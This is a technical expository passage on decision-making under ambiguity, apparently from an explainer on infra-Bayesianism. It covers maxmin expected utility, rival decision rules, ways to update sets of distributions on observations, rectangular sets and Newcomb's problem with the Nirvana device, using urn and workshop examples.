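Expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, in which $h$ can be any act. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken it to constant acts because the full axiom ignores hedging. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black from Urn I. If each bet is mixed half and half with the bet on black, the first mixture gives a 50% chance of the prize whatever colour comes up, and the second is still just the bet on black. The full axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the two mixtures, although the first no longer depends on the contents of the urn. The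 weaker axiom avoids this case because mixing with a constant act can't hedge a bet.

The theorem concerns the first five axioms. An agent satisfies them exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a credal set $C$ such that it considers $f$ at least as good as $g$ if and only if

$$\min_{p\in C}E_p[u(f)]\;\ge\;\min_{p\in C}E_p[u(g)].$$

The utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. If non-degeneracy also holds, the set $C$ is unique. In terms of losses instead of utilities, the agent minimises its upper expected loss.

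The proof turns the axioms into properties of a lower expectation. For every act there is a constant act that the agent likes equally well, and the act's value is the utility of that constant act. By certainty-independence, multiplying an act's utilities by a positive number multiplies its value by the same number, and adding a constant to them adds the same constant to its value. By uncertainty aversion, the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values. Together with monotonicity, these properties mirror the four basic properties of the upper expectation, so the separation of convex sets yields $C$.

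The theorem gives worst-case evaluation a foundation comparable to Savage's for expected utility, but its axiom of uncertainty aversion already assumes caution, so the theorem can't justify it. If the axiom is reversed, so that mixing never helps, the same reasoning leads to an agent that maximises its largest expected utility across the candidate environments.

The set $C$ also may not match the evidence, because the theorem derives $C$ from the agent's preferences. An agent that knows only that $q$ is between 0.2 and 0.6 can satisfy every axiom while using the interval from 0.35 to 0.45. Act A then has an upper expected loss of 0.45, and the agent chooses A, but it has no guarantee if $q$ is 0.6. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer a second interpretation that avoids this mismatch, in which $C$ is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. Under that interpretation, their axioms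 support the minimax rule that Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for problems with no known prior.

### The Bayesian reply

An agent has to act, and a Bayesian can point out that someone who expects a failure rate above 0.5 would also choose B over A. If the agent will behave as if it had a prior anyway, it might as well choose one openly and use it consistently. A worst-case agent doesn't use one prior consistently, because it evaluates A as if $q$ were 0.6 and the reversed act A′ as if $q$ were 0.2.

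This inconsistency can lead the agent to choices that are certain to lose more than the alternatives. Suppose it faces two decisions about the same component on the same day, one between A and a fixed loss of 0.55, and the other between A′ and a fixed loss of 0.55. If it judges them separately, A has a guaranteed loss of 0.6 and A′ has 0.8, so it takes the fixed loss both times, for a total of 1.1. Choosing A and A′ would have given a total of exactly 1, whether or not the component failed. A Bayesian never makes this mistake, because under any single $q$ the expected losses of A and A′ sum to 1, so at least one of them is below 0.55.

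The worst-case agent can avoid the loss by judging both decisions together as one policy, because A and A′ hedge each other. But this makes the rule demanding to apply, since any two decisions that depend on the same unknown quantity may interact in this way.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds, causes further problems when decisions come in sequence. In one of their examples, an agent first decides whether to pay a nonrefundable fee that raises its payoff if the ball is yellow. The agent then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if not, bets on black or red. Suppose the fee raises the yellow payoff from 0 to 10. An agent that judges whole plans by their worst case will plan to bet on black if it hasn't paid the fee, as in bet 1, and on red if it has, as in bet 4. But once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow, the two bets offer the same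 prizes whether it paid or not. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this a version of the sunk-cost fallacy.

The label is a little unfair. The fee lowers every payoff equally, so it does not affect the plan, but the payoff on yellow does affect it, because a bet on red hedges that payoff. So the example is the same violation of the sure-thing principle, in a form that most people will find harder to accept.

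The agent could instead reconsider after learning that the ball isn't yellow. Black then has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and red between 0 and 2/3, so it would switch from red to black. This changes its overall bet from bet 4, whose lowest expected payoff is 6.67, to bet 3, whose lowest is 3.33. If it foresaw the switch, it would pay up to 3.33 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein count this aversion to information among the drawbacks of the approach. It arises because the agent updates each distribution separately and forgets its original plan, so the objection is only as strong as the case for updating that way.

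Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain people's choices in Ellsberg's urn experiments without giving up probabilities. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet on an unfamiliar urn may have filled it, in which case it is sensible to refuse. They think people carry this habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the odds, an idea they credit to Roger Myerson and others. If they are right, worst-case evaluation is a good response to an opponent but a mistake when dealing with an ordinary unreliable component.

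### Whether the agent needs the smallest bound

The third premise, that only the worst candidate gives a bound, follows from the definition of the guaranteed loss. An optimistic agent that picked A because its loss might be as low as 0.2 would have no guarantee of a loss that low.

But every act has a bound of this kind. If the agent only wants some limit on its loss, A provides one at 0.6. The argument for B requires the agent to want the smallest possible limit, even if that means larger losses under the other candidates. That is a much stronger desire, and it can lead to poor choices. If B had a loss of 0.59, a minimax agent would still choose it. This would lower its worst case by 0.01, but its expected loss would be 0.39 higher than A's if $q$ turned out to be 0.2.

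An agent with a less extreme aim could set a ceiling on the guaranteed loss and choose the option with the lowest average loss among those that meet it. With a ceiling of 0.65, both A and B qualify, and the agent would choose A, which has the lower average under the uniform prior. With a ceiling of 0.5, only B qualifies. Choosing the smallest bound makes most sense when an opponent influences the odds, or when someone else relies on a promise about the agent's performance and a tighter promise is more useful.

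### What the rival rules choose

Other decision rules express other aims. Suppose the agent has to choose between A and B without randomising:

| Rule | Act A | Act B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average under the uniform prior | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
| Hurwicz's rule with equal weights | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
| Minimax regret | 0.1 | 0.3 | A |
| Levi's E-admissibility | best if $q\le 0.5$ | best if $q\ge 0.5$ | A or B |
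| Upper expected loss | 0.6 | 0.5 | B |

An agent that averages uses the same probabilities for every decision, so it obeys the sure-thing principle and never accepts the two fixed losses of 0.55. But it depends on a prior that its evidence doesn't support, and it doesn't limit its loss if that prior is badly wrong.

Hurwicz's rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of an act's largest and smallest expected losses. It needs only one number, the weight $\alpha$ on the largest loss. For act A the average is $0.6\alpha+0.2(1-\alpha)$, so the agent chooses B only if $\alpha$ is above 0.75. The rule takes account of both good and bad cases, but the agent no longer has the smallest bound and has to justify its choice of $\alpha$.

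With only two outcomes, Hurwicz's rule with $\alpha$ above a half is the same as worst-case evaluation over a narrower interval. In the workshop, $\alpha=0.75$ gives an interval from 0.3 to 0.5. Equal weights shrink the interval to the single point 0.4, which is why the first two rows of the table agree. An agent with equal weights would also be indifferent between Ellsberg's urns.

Minimax regret picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. An agent that chooses A never does much worse than it could have done with full knowledge of $q$. But it gives up the lower ceiling on its loss, and its choice between two acts can depend on an option that it rejects. Suppose the workshop adds an act C, with a loss of 0.7 if the component works and 0 if it fails:

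| | Regret at $q=0.2$ | Regret at $q=0.6$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Act B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Act C | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

The agent now switches from A to B, although it doesn't want C. Many decision theorists consider this a defect, but Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, thinks that a rational agent facing ambiguity should aim for robustness, and that robust choices can legitimately depend on the context. He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the existing theories of ambiguity aversion don't show Ellsberg's choices to be rational.

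Minimax regret is closer to worst-case evaluation than it looks. Let $V(p)$ be the smallest expected loss of any available act under the distribution $p$. The agent then minimises

$$\max_{p\in C}\bigl(E_p[L]-V(p)\bigr),$$

which is an upper expected loss with a fixed amount subtracted for each distribution. The offsets in general infradistributions can express this. However, these offsets depend on the losses and the available acts, so the resulting belief doesn't describe the component alone.

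An agent that follows Levi's rule never picks an act that is inferior under every member of its set, and as Troffaes notes, a smaller credal set never makes the rule permit more acts. Worst-case evaluation lacks this property. If the workshop agent learns that $q$ is at most 0.45, it drops B and chooses A, which it had previously rejected. But Levi's rule often doesn't settle the choice. In the workshop it leaves both acts open, and an agent that then picks A has a guaranteed loss of only 0.6.

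Levi's rule permits three of the six gambles on Troffaes's coin. A weaker rule called maximality, which excludes an act only if every distribution in the set favours the same alternative over it, permits four. Worst-case evaluation selects one. Troffaes considers worst-case evaluation appropriate for someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution, and notes that it usually gives a single answer even under complete ignorance. He also cites Teddy Seidenfeld's argument against using it when decisions come in sequence.

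### The charge of pessimism

Critics of infra-Bayesianism worry that an agent that prepares for the worst will do nothing else. For example, a meteor might come through the workshop roof today, and that would be worse for the agent than any failed component.

The agent judges each act by its worst expected loss across the candidates, not by its worst possible outcome. If every candidate gives a meteor strike a probability of at most one in a million, the strike can add at most a millionth of the maximum loss to any act's expected loss.

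The harder case is an agent that can't put any such limit on the meteor. It can still give a probability to each of its partial descriptions. Suppose it puts a weight of 0.95 on the ordinary workshop, with $q$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.05 on a description in which anything could happen, including the meteor. If every act has an upper expected loss of 1 under the second description, the overall figures are

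$$0.95\times0.6+0.05=0.62\ \text{for A},\qquad 0.95\times0.5+0.05=0.525\ \text{for B}.$$

The meteor adds 0.05 to both acts, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The same is true of any description under which all acts are equally bad or equally good.

The reply is that acts are rarely exactly equal, even in a disaster. An agent that expects a meteor could spend the day saying goodbye to its friends. Suppose the upper expected loss of doing so is 0.97 in the meteor description, compared with 1 for B, and 0.9 in the ordinary workshop, compared with 0.5 for B. Without weights on the two descriptions, the agent compares only the larger figures, 0.97 and 1, and spends the day on goodbyes. This lowers its upper expected loss by 0.03 in the hopeless meteor case but raises it by 0.4 in the ordinary workshop.

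With the weights, B has an upper expected loss of 0.525 and the goodbyes have about 0.90, so the agent goes to work. The goodbyes would be the better choice only if the meteor description had a weight above 0.93. A small precaution can still be worthwhile at a weight of 0.05. If a phone call adds 0.001 to the loss on an ordinary day and saves 0.03 under the meteor description, the agent should make it, which seems reasonable.

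Some disastrous descriptions still affect the agent's choice. Under "Everything is lost unless the agent does X", X is much better than any other act, and the agent may be able to imagine such a description for every X. If these are the only descriptions that distinguish the acts, the agent will do the X in whichever description has the largest weight. A Bayesian agent with similar hypotheses has the same problem.

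Weighting the descriptions answers the objection that judging by the worst candidate is too pessimistic, but it also limits the premise that the agent has no prior. An agent that assigns "95% ordinary, 5% anything" has a probability for its most drastic uncertainty, so its Knightian uncertainty covers only what happens within each description. If it has no basis for the 95%, small differences under the meteor description can decide what it does.

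### The choice of the set

A critic can also ask where the interval from 0.2 to 0.6 came from. The agent would have chosen A if the upper limit were 0.49, and B if it were 0.51. A Bayesian's choice changes at the same point, when the expected failure rate passes 0.5. Choosing a set therefore seems as arbitrary as choosing a prior.

Bayesians have no ready method to replace it. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) accept that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. But this only shows that both approaches have the problem.

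The best reply is that an agent can err on the safe side with a set but not with a prior. A Bayesian that raises its expected failure rate becomes more cautious about A but less cautious about A′, so no single prior is cautious about both. An agent with a credal set can widen its interval at both ends. If it is unsure whether the upper limit should be 0.6 or 0.7, for example, it can use 0.7. If the old interval contained the true rate, the new one does too, so the guarantee still holds for every act at once.

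To choose the interval, the agent has to decide whether it can rule out a failure rate of 0.7, which a manufacturer's test or a physical limit on wear may settle. The same information may not help it choose a prior, because that requires deciding how probable each rate is.

But widening the set can weaken the bound, so the agent has to limit the set's width. Wherever it sets the limit, it gives full consideration to a rate just inside and ignores one just outside.

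Offsets can soften this edge. Let $c(p)$ be a nonnegative penalty for each distribution $p$, with a penalty of zero for those that the agent takes fully seriously. The agent then evaluates a loss by

$$U_c(L)=\max_p\bigl(E_p[L]-c(p)\bigr),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E_p[L]\le U_c(L)+c(p)\ \text{for every } p.$$

If the true distribution has a small penalty, the agent's bound fails by at most that penalty, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the penalty grows instead of disappearing outside a fixed set of distributions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a 2008 result by Cerreia, Maccheroni and colleagues that a more general formula of this type represents every ambiguity-averse preference that satisfies some standard axioms. Using penalties requires the agent to choose one for every distribution, which takes more judgement than choosing the two ends of an interval.

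## Updating on what is observed

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's agent switched its bet from red to black after learning that the ball wasn't yellow, because it had conditioned each distribution in its set separately. Infra-Bayesians use a different rule, which accounts for losses in branches that the observation has ruled out and never gives an agent a reason to abandon a plan that had the smallest worst-case loss.

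### How separate conditioning reverses a plan

This example uses the same urn with red and black exchanged, so 40 balls are red and the other 80 are black or yellow. Red has probability 1/3, black has some probability $b$ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has probability $2/3-b$. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the game ends with a loss of 0. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black, and its loss is 0 if the bet is right and 1 if it is wrong.

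Before the draw, the agent compares two plans. "Bet on black if the ball isn't yellow" loses only when the ball is red, so its expected loss is 1/3 whatever $b$ is. "Bet on red if the ball isn't yellow" loses when the ball is black, so its expected loss is $b$. Since $b$ can be as high as 2/3, the agent chooses the first plan.

The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow. Member-by-member conditioning applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set and collects the results:

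$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+b}.$$

The probability of red is now 1 if the urn has no black balls and 1/3 if it has no yellow ones. The upper expected loss is therefore 1 for betting on black and 2/3 for betting on red. The agent switches to red, even though its plan already accounted for this observation.

The division in Bayes' rule causes the reversal. In an urn without black balls, a ball that isn't yellow comes up only a third of the time, so a bet on black loses at most 1/3 on average. Conditioning divides this loss by 1/3, which triples it. In an urn without yellow balls, the agent always has to bet, so the division changes nothing. Before the draw, the agent weighted its loss in each urn by how often it would have to bet there, but updating each urn's probabilities separately removes that weighting.

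Member-by-member conditioning still has many supporters. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives it from axioms about choice and credits several earlier proposals from around 1990. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defines a well-known alternative, the maximum likelihood rule, for sets of distributions. This rule keeps only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability, then conditions those. Here only the urn without yellow balls remains. Black then has an upper expected loss of 1/3 and red has 2/3, so the agent keeps its plan. But the rule fails in a different version of the game.

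### The infra-Bayesian update

Let $E$ be the observed event and $C$ the agent's credal set. Let $L(x)$ be the loss of the act under consideration for each outcome $x$ in $E$, and let $g(x)$ be the loss for each outcome outside $E$. The update has three steps:

1. Restrict each distribution $p$ in $C$ to the outcomes in $E$, without dividing by $p(E)$. What remains is a contribution, whose total mass may be below 1.
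2. Give each restricted measure an offset $b_p=\sum_{x\notin E}p(x)g(x)$, the expected loss on the branches that the observation ruled out.
3. Normalise the whole set once, with the same subtraction and the same division for every member.

Before the last step, the upper expected loss of an act is

$$R(L)=\max_{p\in C}\Bigl[\sum_{x\in E}p(x)L(x)+b_p\Bigr].$$

Write $R(0)$ for the value when the agent has no loss anywhere in $E$, and $R(1)$ for the value when it has a loss of 1 everywhere in $E$. The updated figure is

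$$U(L\mid E,g)=\frac{R(L)-R(0)}{R(1)-R(0)}.$$

Subtracting $R(0)$ removes the part of the guaranteed loss that the agent would have even if it lost nothing after $E$. Dividing by $R(1)-R(0)$ rescales the result so that an act certain to lose 1 scores 1. This denominator measures how much the agent's behaviour after $E$ can affect its guaranteed loss, and it has the same role as the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule.

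Aryal and colleagues give the same update for rewards and lower expectations. In their version, the offset records value that the observation has already determined, and carrying it forward keeps later evaluations consistent with the original one.

In the urn example, the agent loses nothing if the ball is yellow, so $g=0$ and every offset is 0. $R(0)$ is also 0, and $R(1)$, the largest probability that the ball isn't yellow, is 1, so normalising changes nothing. The figures remain 1/3 for black and 2/3 for red, and the agent bets on black as planned.

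### What happens when yellow has a cost

Now suppose the agent has a loss of 1 if the ball is yellow. Nothing else changes, and the agent still can't do anything about yellow balls. Each row of the table describes one possible urn. The last two columns give the expected loss of each plan, including the offset.

| Black balls | Mass on red | Mass on black | Offset | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
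| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 40 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 80 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Beforehand, betting on red has a guaranteed loss of 2/3 and betting on black has a guaranteed loss of 1, so the agent plans to bet on red. It plans to bet on black when drawing yellow carries no loss, so the two plans together show Ellsberg's pattern again.

For the update, $R(0)$ is 2/3, because the 80 unknown balls could all be yellow, and $R(1)$ is 1. The updated figures are

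$$\text{red: }\frac{2/3-2/3}{1-2/3}=0,\qquad \text{black: }\frac{1-2/3}{1-2/3}=1.$$

The figure of 0 means that betting on red adds nothing to the loss of 2/3 that the agent couldn't have ruled out anyway, although the bet can still lose. If the urn has more black balls, the bet loses more often, but the agent loses from a yellow draw less often by the same amount.

The agent knows the same things about the urn in both games, makes the same observation and has the same two bets left. It bets on black in one game and on red in the other, so the update depends on the loss in a branch that didn't happen. The two older rules ignore that loss, and each of them reverses the plan in one of the games:

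| | Yellow costs 0: black | Yellow costs 0: red | Yellow costs 1: black | Yellow costs 1: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Member by member | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |

### Why the original plan survives

Consider two acts with losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ after the observation. Both leave the loss $g$ on the other branches unchanged. Before the observation, the guaranteed loss of each whole plan is $R(L_1)$ or $R(L_2)$, because $R(L)$ is just the upper expectation of a quantity that equals $L$ on $E$ and $g$ elsewhere. Rearranging the definition of the update gives

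$$R(L)=R(0)+\bigl[R(1)-R(0)\bigr]\,U(L\mid E,g).$$

The numbers $R(0)$ and $R(1)$ don't depend on which act the agent is considering. If $R(1)$ is larger than $R(0)$, then $L_1$ has a lower updated figure than $L_2$ exactly when its plan had a lower guaranteed loss before the observation. So if the agent's plan was the best available, carrying it out is still the best choice after the observation.

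Bayes' rule is the special case where the set has a single member $p$. Then $R(L)=p(E)\,E_p[L\mid E]+b_p$, $R(0)=b_p$ and $R(1)=p(E)+b_p$, so

$$U(L\mid E,g)=\frac{p(E)\,E_p[L\mid E]}{p(E)}=E_p[L\mid E].$$

The offset cancels, so a Bayesian agent can ignore the branches that didn't happen. In a larger set, the members have different offsets, and subtracting a single number doesn't remove them all.

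Updating on $E$ and then on $F$, with the same losses on the excluded branches, gives the same result as updating once on both, so the order of observations doesn't matter. Both procedures rescale the same upper expectation, and normalisation fixes the scale by requiring that a guaranteed loss of 0 scores 0 and a guaranteed loss of 1 scores 1.

The update fails when $R(1)=R(0)$. For a single distribution, this happens only if the observation had probability 0, but for a larger set it can happen after ordinary observations. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the urn and yellow costs 1. The urn might contain only yellow balls, so the guaranteed loss is 1 whatever the agent would bet if the ball were another colour. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the formula divides 0 by 0, and the agent has no basis for choosing a bet. It had no basis for choosing one before the draw either, because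 every plan had the same guaranteed loss.

The agent also has to know $g$, which includes the losses from whatever it would have done on the other branches, so it has to remember its plan. An agent that could work out a complete minimax policy at the start wouldn't need to update, since it could follow that policy. Updating is useful to an agent that leaves some planning until it knows which branch it is on.

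### Why a set of distributions isn't enough

The offsets and the unequal masses may look like needless complications. Could the agent instead replace its credal set with another credal set, chosen so as to preserve its plans? Suppose yellow costs 1/2, and consider an act with a loss of $x$ if the ball is red and $y$ if it is black. The update gives

$$U(x,y)=\tfrac12x+\max\{0,\,y-\tfrac12\}.$$

A loss of 1/2 on black alone scores 0, the same as no loss, because a black ball is then no worse than a yellow one. A loss of 1 on black alone scores 1/2. No credal set gives this ranking. If the upper expectation of the smaller loss is 0, every distribution in the set gives black probability 0, so the upper expectation of the larger loss is also 0.

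Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use variants of the same urn to prove more generally that no update that produces an ordinary set of distributions on the observed event can always preserve the agent's whole ranking of the available acts. They therefore require only that the plan the agent chose remain one of the best. They consider this the core of consistency, since an agent can only go back on a plan it actually made.

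An agent can achieve this by conditioning some members of its set and dropping others, but the members that it keeps have to depend on the options. In one of their examples, the urn has between 30 and 50 black balls, and the agent may also take a hedge, with a loss of 17/36 whether the ball is red or black. These are the guaranteed losses before the draw:

| | Bet on black | Bet on red | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
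| Yellow costs 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.354 |
| Yellow costs 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.692 |

To keep betting on black in the first game, the agent can retain only distributions that give red a probability of at most 17/36, given that the ball isn't yellow. To keep betting on red in the second, it can retain only those that make this probability at least 19/36, and no distribution meets both conditions.

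Hanany and Klibanoff show that any consistent rule of this type must sometimes give different results for different menus, even if the chosen act is the same. The infra-Bayesian update depends only on the observation and the losses assigned to the outcomes it rules out, and it preserves the whole ranking. However, its result is harder to interpret as a belief about the ball. For example, if drawing yellow gives a loss of 1, normalising triples every mass, so the urn without yellow balls ends up with a total mass of 3 and an offset of −2.

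Mark Machina and David Schmeidler proposed this ranking in 1992, according to Hanany and Klibanoff. After an observation, an agent should compare acts by comparing the complete plans they belong to, with the other branches held fixed. The infra-Bayesian update applies this principle to worst-case evaluation and stores the information it needs in masses and offsets.

### Whether unrealised branches should matter

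Many decision theorists hold that only what can still happen should affect a choice, a principle known in this literature as consequentialism. Epstein and Schneider (2002) adopt it as an axiom in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*. Under this axiom, if two acts have the same consequences wherever the agent might still be, the agent must be indifferent between them.

In the urn example, once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the cost of yellow can't affect its loss. Yet if someone tells the agent that a yellow ball would have cost 1, not 0 as it had believed, an infra-Bayesian agent that uses the corrected cost in its update will move its bet from black to red. It does so although it has learned nothing about the ball or the payoffs still open to it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's comparison with the sunk-cost fallacy is most persuasive here.

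The reply is that an agent that ignores the other branches does worse by its own original standard. When yellow incurs no loss, the plan to bet on black has a guaranteed loss of 1/3. An agent that will switch to red can't carry out that plan, and its actual policy has a guaranteed loss of 2/3. If it foresees the switch, it should accept an extra loss of up to 1/3 to commit itself to black.

This reply is strongest when the agent is judged by a whole run of decisions. Suppose the agent faces a new urn every day and loses nothing when the ball is yellow. Betting on black whenever the ball isn't yellow has an expected loss of 1/3 a day, whatever the urns contain, while betting on red can have an expected loss as high as 2/3. Yellow balls that didn't come up today come up on other days, so the agent has a practical reason to take them into account. The designer of a learning algorithm has the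 same reason, because the usual performance guarantees concern the whole run as seen from the start.

The case for the infra-Bayesian update is weaker for a single decision. If the urn has no black balls, a ball that isn't yellow must be red, and a bet on black is certain to lose. The figure of 1/3 for black is therefore not a bound on the agent's expected loss given that the ball isn't yellow. Member-by-member conditioning does give such a bound, which is 1 for black and 2/3 for red. The infra-Bayesian update minimises the bound for the whole plan, while member-by-member conditioning minimises the bound for the part that remains, and in the urn no single bet minimises both. An agent that cares only about the remaining part, and can't be held to its earlier plan, has little reason to accept the infra-Bayesian answer.

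Worst-case evaluation requires some compromise. Hanany and Klibanoff cite results by several economists that, under standard assumptions, consequentialism, consistency over time and a principle called reduction together imply expected utility and Bayes' rule. Reduction means that the agent cares only about which outcome its plan produces in each state of the world, not about how or when the uncertainty resolves. Member-by-member conditioning gives up consistency, and the infra-Bayesian update gives up consequentialism. A few authors give up reduction. Others accept the inconsistency and assume that the agent foresees its later choices and plans around them, an approach that goes back to Robert Strotz in the 1950s.

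### Sets for which separate conditioning is consistent

An agent can also keep all three principles if it uses only sets that Epstein and Schneider call rectangular, whose parts can be freely recombined without leaving the set. In the simplest case, the agent will learn whether $E$ happened. The set is then rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines the probability of $E$ from one member, the probabilities given $E$ from another, and the probabilities given not-$E$ from a third.

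Let $U_E(L)$ be the upper expected loss after conditioning each member on $E$, and let $U_{E^c}(g)$ be the same figure for not-$E$. For a rectangular set, the guaranteed loss of a whole plan is

$$\max_t\bigl[t\,U_E(L)+(1-t)\,U_{E^c}(g)\bigr],$$

where $t$ ranges over the probabilities that the set allows for $E$. If these are all above 0, lowering $U_E(L)$ always lowers the total. An agent that conditions separately and picks the best act on each branch therefore carries out its best overall plan. The infra-Bayesian update ranks the acts in the same way, so on these sets the two methods don't disagree about what to do.

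Suppose an agent judges by the worst case at every stage, in the sense of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, and also satisfies consequentialism and a few technical conditions. Epstein and Schneider's main theorem shows that its choices are consistent over time if and only if its set is rectangular and it conditions each member of the set separately.

The set for the urn isn't rectangular. It allows any probability from 1/3 to 1 that the ball isn't yellow, and any probability from 1/3 to 1 that a non-yellow ball is red, but these two probabilities are linked because the overall probability of red is always 1/3. The smallest rectangular set that contains it drops this link, so the probability of red, the only proportion the agent knew exactly, can now be anything from 1/9 to 1. If drawing yellow brings no loss, the guaranteed loss of betting on black rises from 1/3 to 1, while that of betting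 on red stays at 2/3. The agent is now consistent, but only because it prefers red from the beginning.

Epstein and Schneider find the same reversal in a nearly identical urn and acknowledge that consistency over time is a problem in such cases. They add that rectangularity depends on what the agent learns first. If it first learns whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular and separate conditioning does no harm.

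They consider rectangular sets natural when an agent's knowledge concerns one step at a time. One of their examples is a random walk in which the probability of moving up lies in a fixed interval at every step, whatever happened earlier. The workshop example has the same structure if the component's failure rate can take any value from 0.2 to 0.6 each day. The semidirect product builds rectangular sets.

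But if the rate is unknown and stays the same every day, the set isn't rectangular, and making it so has a cost. Suppose the workshop runs for two days, backup B isn't available, and the agent can't randomise. It can choose A on the first day and the reversed act A′ on the second. With a constant rate $q$, the average expected loss is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[q+(1-q)\bigr]=0.5.$$

No other policy guarantees a lower expected loss, because at $q=0.5$ every policy has an expected loss of 0.5. If the agent conditions each member of the set separately, it abandons this plan after the first day, whether or not the component failed. Every rate from 0.2 to 0.6 is still possible, so the upper expected loss for the second day is 0.6 for A and 0.8 for A′.

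The smallest rectangular set lets the rate change overnight. The plan then has a guaranteed loss of 0.7, because the rate could be 0.6 on the first day and 0.2 on the second. The agent does best to choose A twice, for a guaranteed loss of 0.6. Choosing A twice is consistent, but it loses the hedge between the two days. With the infra-Bayesian update, the agent can keep the smaller set and the guarantee of 0.5. If the component fails on the first day, the offset still includes the loss that A′ would have brought on the other branch. Switching to A would then raise the whole plan's guaranteed loss to 0.56, so the agent stays with A′.

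Epstein and Schneider respond to worries about the larger, rectangular set by distinguishing it from the set of distributions that an agent considers possible, which describes the agent's environment. The rectangular set describes the agent's preferences and already includes its reasoning backwards from later decisions, so the extra distributions need not be realistic. However, if the agent wants a bound on its losses, each extra distribution either weakens the bound or leaves it unchanged.

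## Environments that predict or contain the agent

The environments considered so far react only to what the agent has done. Heavy use may wear out the workshop's component, but the component can't fail because of what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. Parts of the real world may not fit this assumption. A supplier who knows how the agent decides can act on a forecast of its choice, and a second computer running the same program will make the same choice in another workshop.

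### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. The clear box always contains 1. The opaque box contains 10 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The predictor decides what to put in the opaque box before the agent chooses, and its forecasts are never wrong. An agent that "one-boxes" (takes only the opaque box) therefore gets 10, and an agent that "two-boxes" (takes both) gets 1.

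The usual definition of an environment makes two-boxing look better because, under it, the probability of an event can't depend on a later choice. Let $f$ be the probability that the opaque box is full. The expected payoff is $10f$ for one-boxing and $10f+1$ for two-boxing. Two-boxing is better by 1 for every $f$, so it is better under every prior and every credal set over $f$. If the agent knows nothing about $f$, one-boxing guarantees 0 and two-boxing guarantees 1.

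One could leave the box out and use an environment that pays 10 after one-boxing and 1 after two-boxing. This gives the right payoffs, but it stops working if the agent can see into both boxes. Suppose the predictor puts in the 10 only if it forecasts that the agent would one-box on seeing it. Whether the agent sees the 10 then depends on its policy for a history that may never occur. The rule $\mu(o\mid h,a)$ takes a history and an action but no policy, so it can't express this dependence.

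Kosoy told Filan that such problems are inherently non-realizable. The predictor simulates the agent, so the agent can't also simulate the predictor. The same difficulty arises when several agents try to predict one another, because they can't all have exact models of the others.

### The device called Nirvana

Infra-Bayesians can turn Newcomb's problem back into an ordinary list of candidates:

1. Make one candidate environment for each possible prediction.
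2. In each candidate, fill the opaque box as that prediction requires.
3. If the agent's act contradicts the prediction, send the agent to "Nirvana", an imaginary outcome at least as good as any real one.
4. Judge each act by its worst candidate.

| | Candidate that predicts one-boxing | Candidate that predicts two-boxing | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
| Two-boxing | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

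The agent one-boxes. No one can take more than 11 from the boxes, so we can define the loss as 1 − payoff/11. Nirvana then has a loss of 0, one-boxing has a guaranteed loss of 1/11, and two-boxing has a guaranteed loss of 10/11.

A perfect predictor never lets the contradictory cases happen, so they shouldn't affect the bound. Giving them a loss of 0 ensures this, because adding a 0 to a list of losses never changes the largest one. If the contradictory cases kept the payoffs that the boxes would give, 0 for one-boxing and 11 for two-boxing, the guaranteed payoffs would go back to 0 and 1.

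For problems with many turns, *Proofs Theorems 6-8, Propositions 2, 3* gives the formal rule. The environment's hidden state is a "destiny", a complete sequence of actions and observations. If the agent's next action matches the one in the destiny, the agent receives the destiny's next observation. (The rule also allows Nirvana at this point, but the worst case never includes it.) If the action differs, the agent enters Nirvana and stays there whatever it does.

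The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it fills the box wrongly 10% of the time. Each candidate now assumes an act and draws the contents of the box with that error rate. If the agent performs the assumed act, its expected payoff is 9 for one-boxing and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 for two-boxing. If it does anything else, it goes to Nirvana, but a mistake by the predictor doesn't send it there. One-boxing therefore guarantees an expected payoff of 9, and two-boxing guarantees 2.

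The device requires the agent to choose without randomising. Suppose Nirvana is worth 11 and the agent one-boxes with probability 10/11. Each candidate then sends it to Nirvana some of the time, and its expected payoff is about 10.09 under both. This is more than the 10 from always one-boxing, but part of it comes from a reward that doesn't exist. Diffractor and Vanessa prevent this by allowing only deterministic policies.

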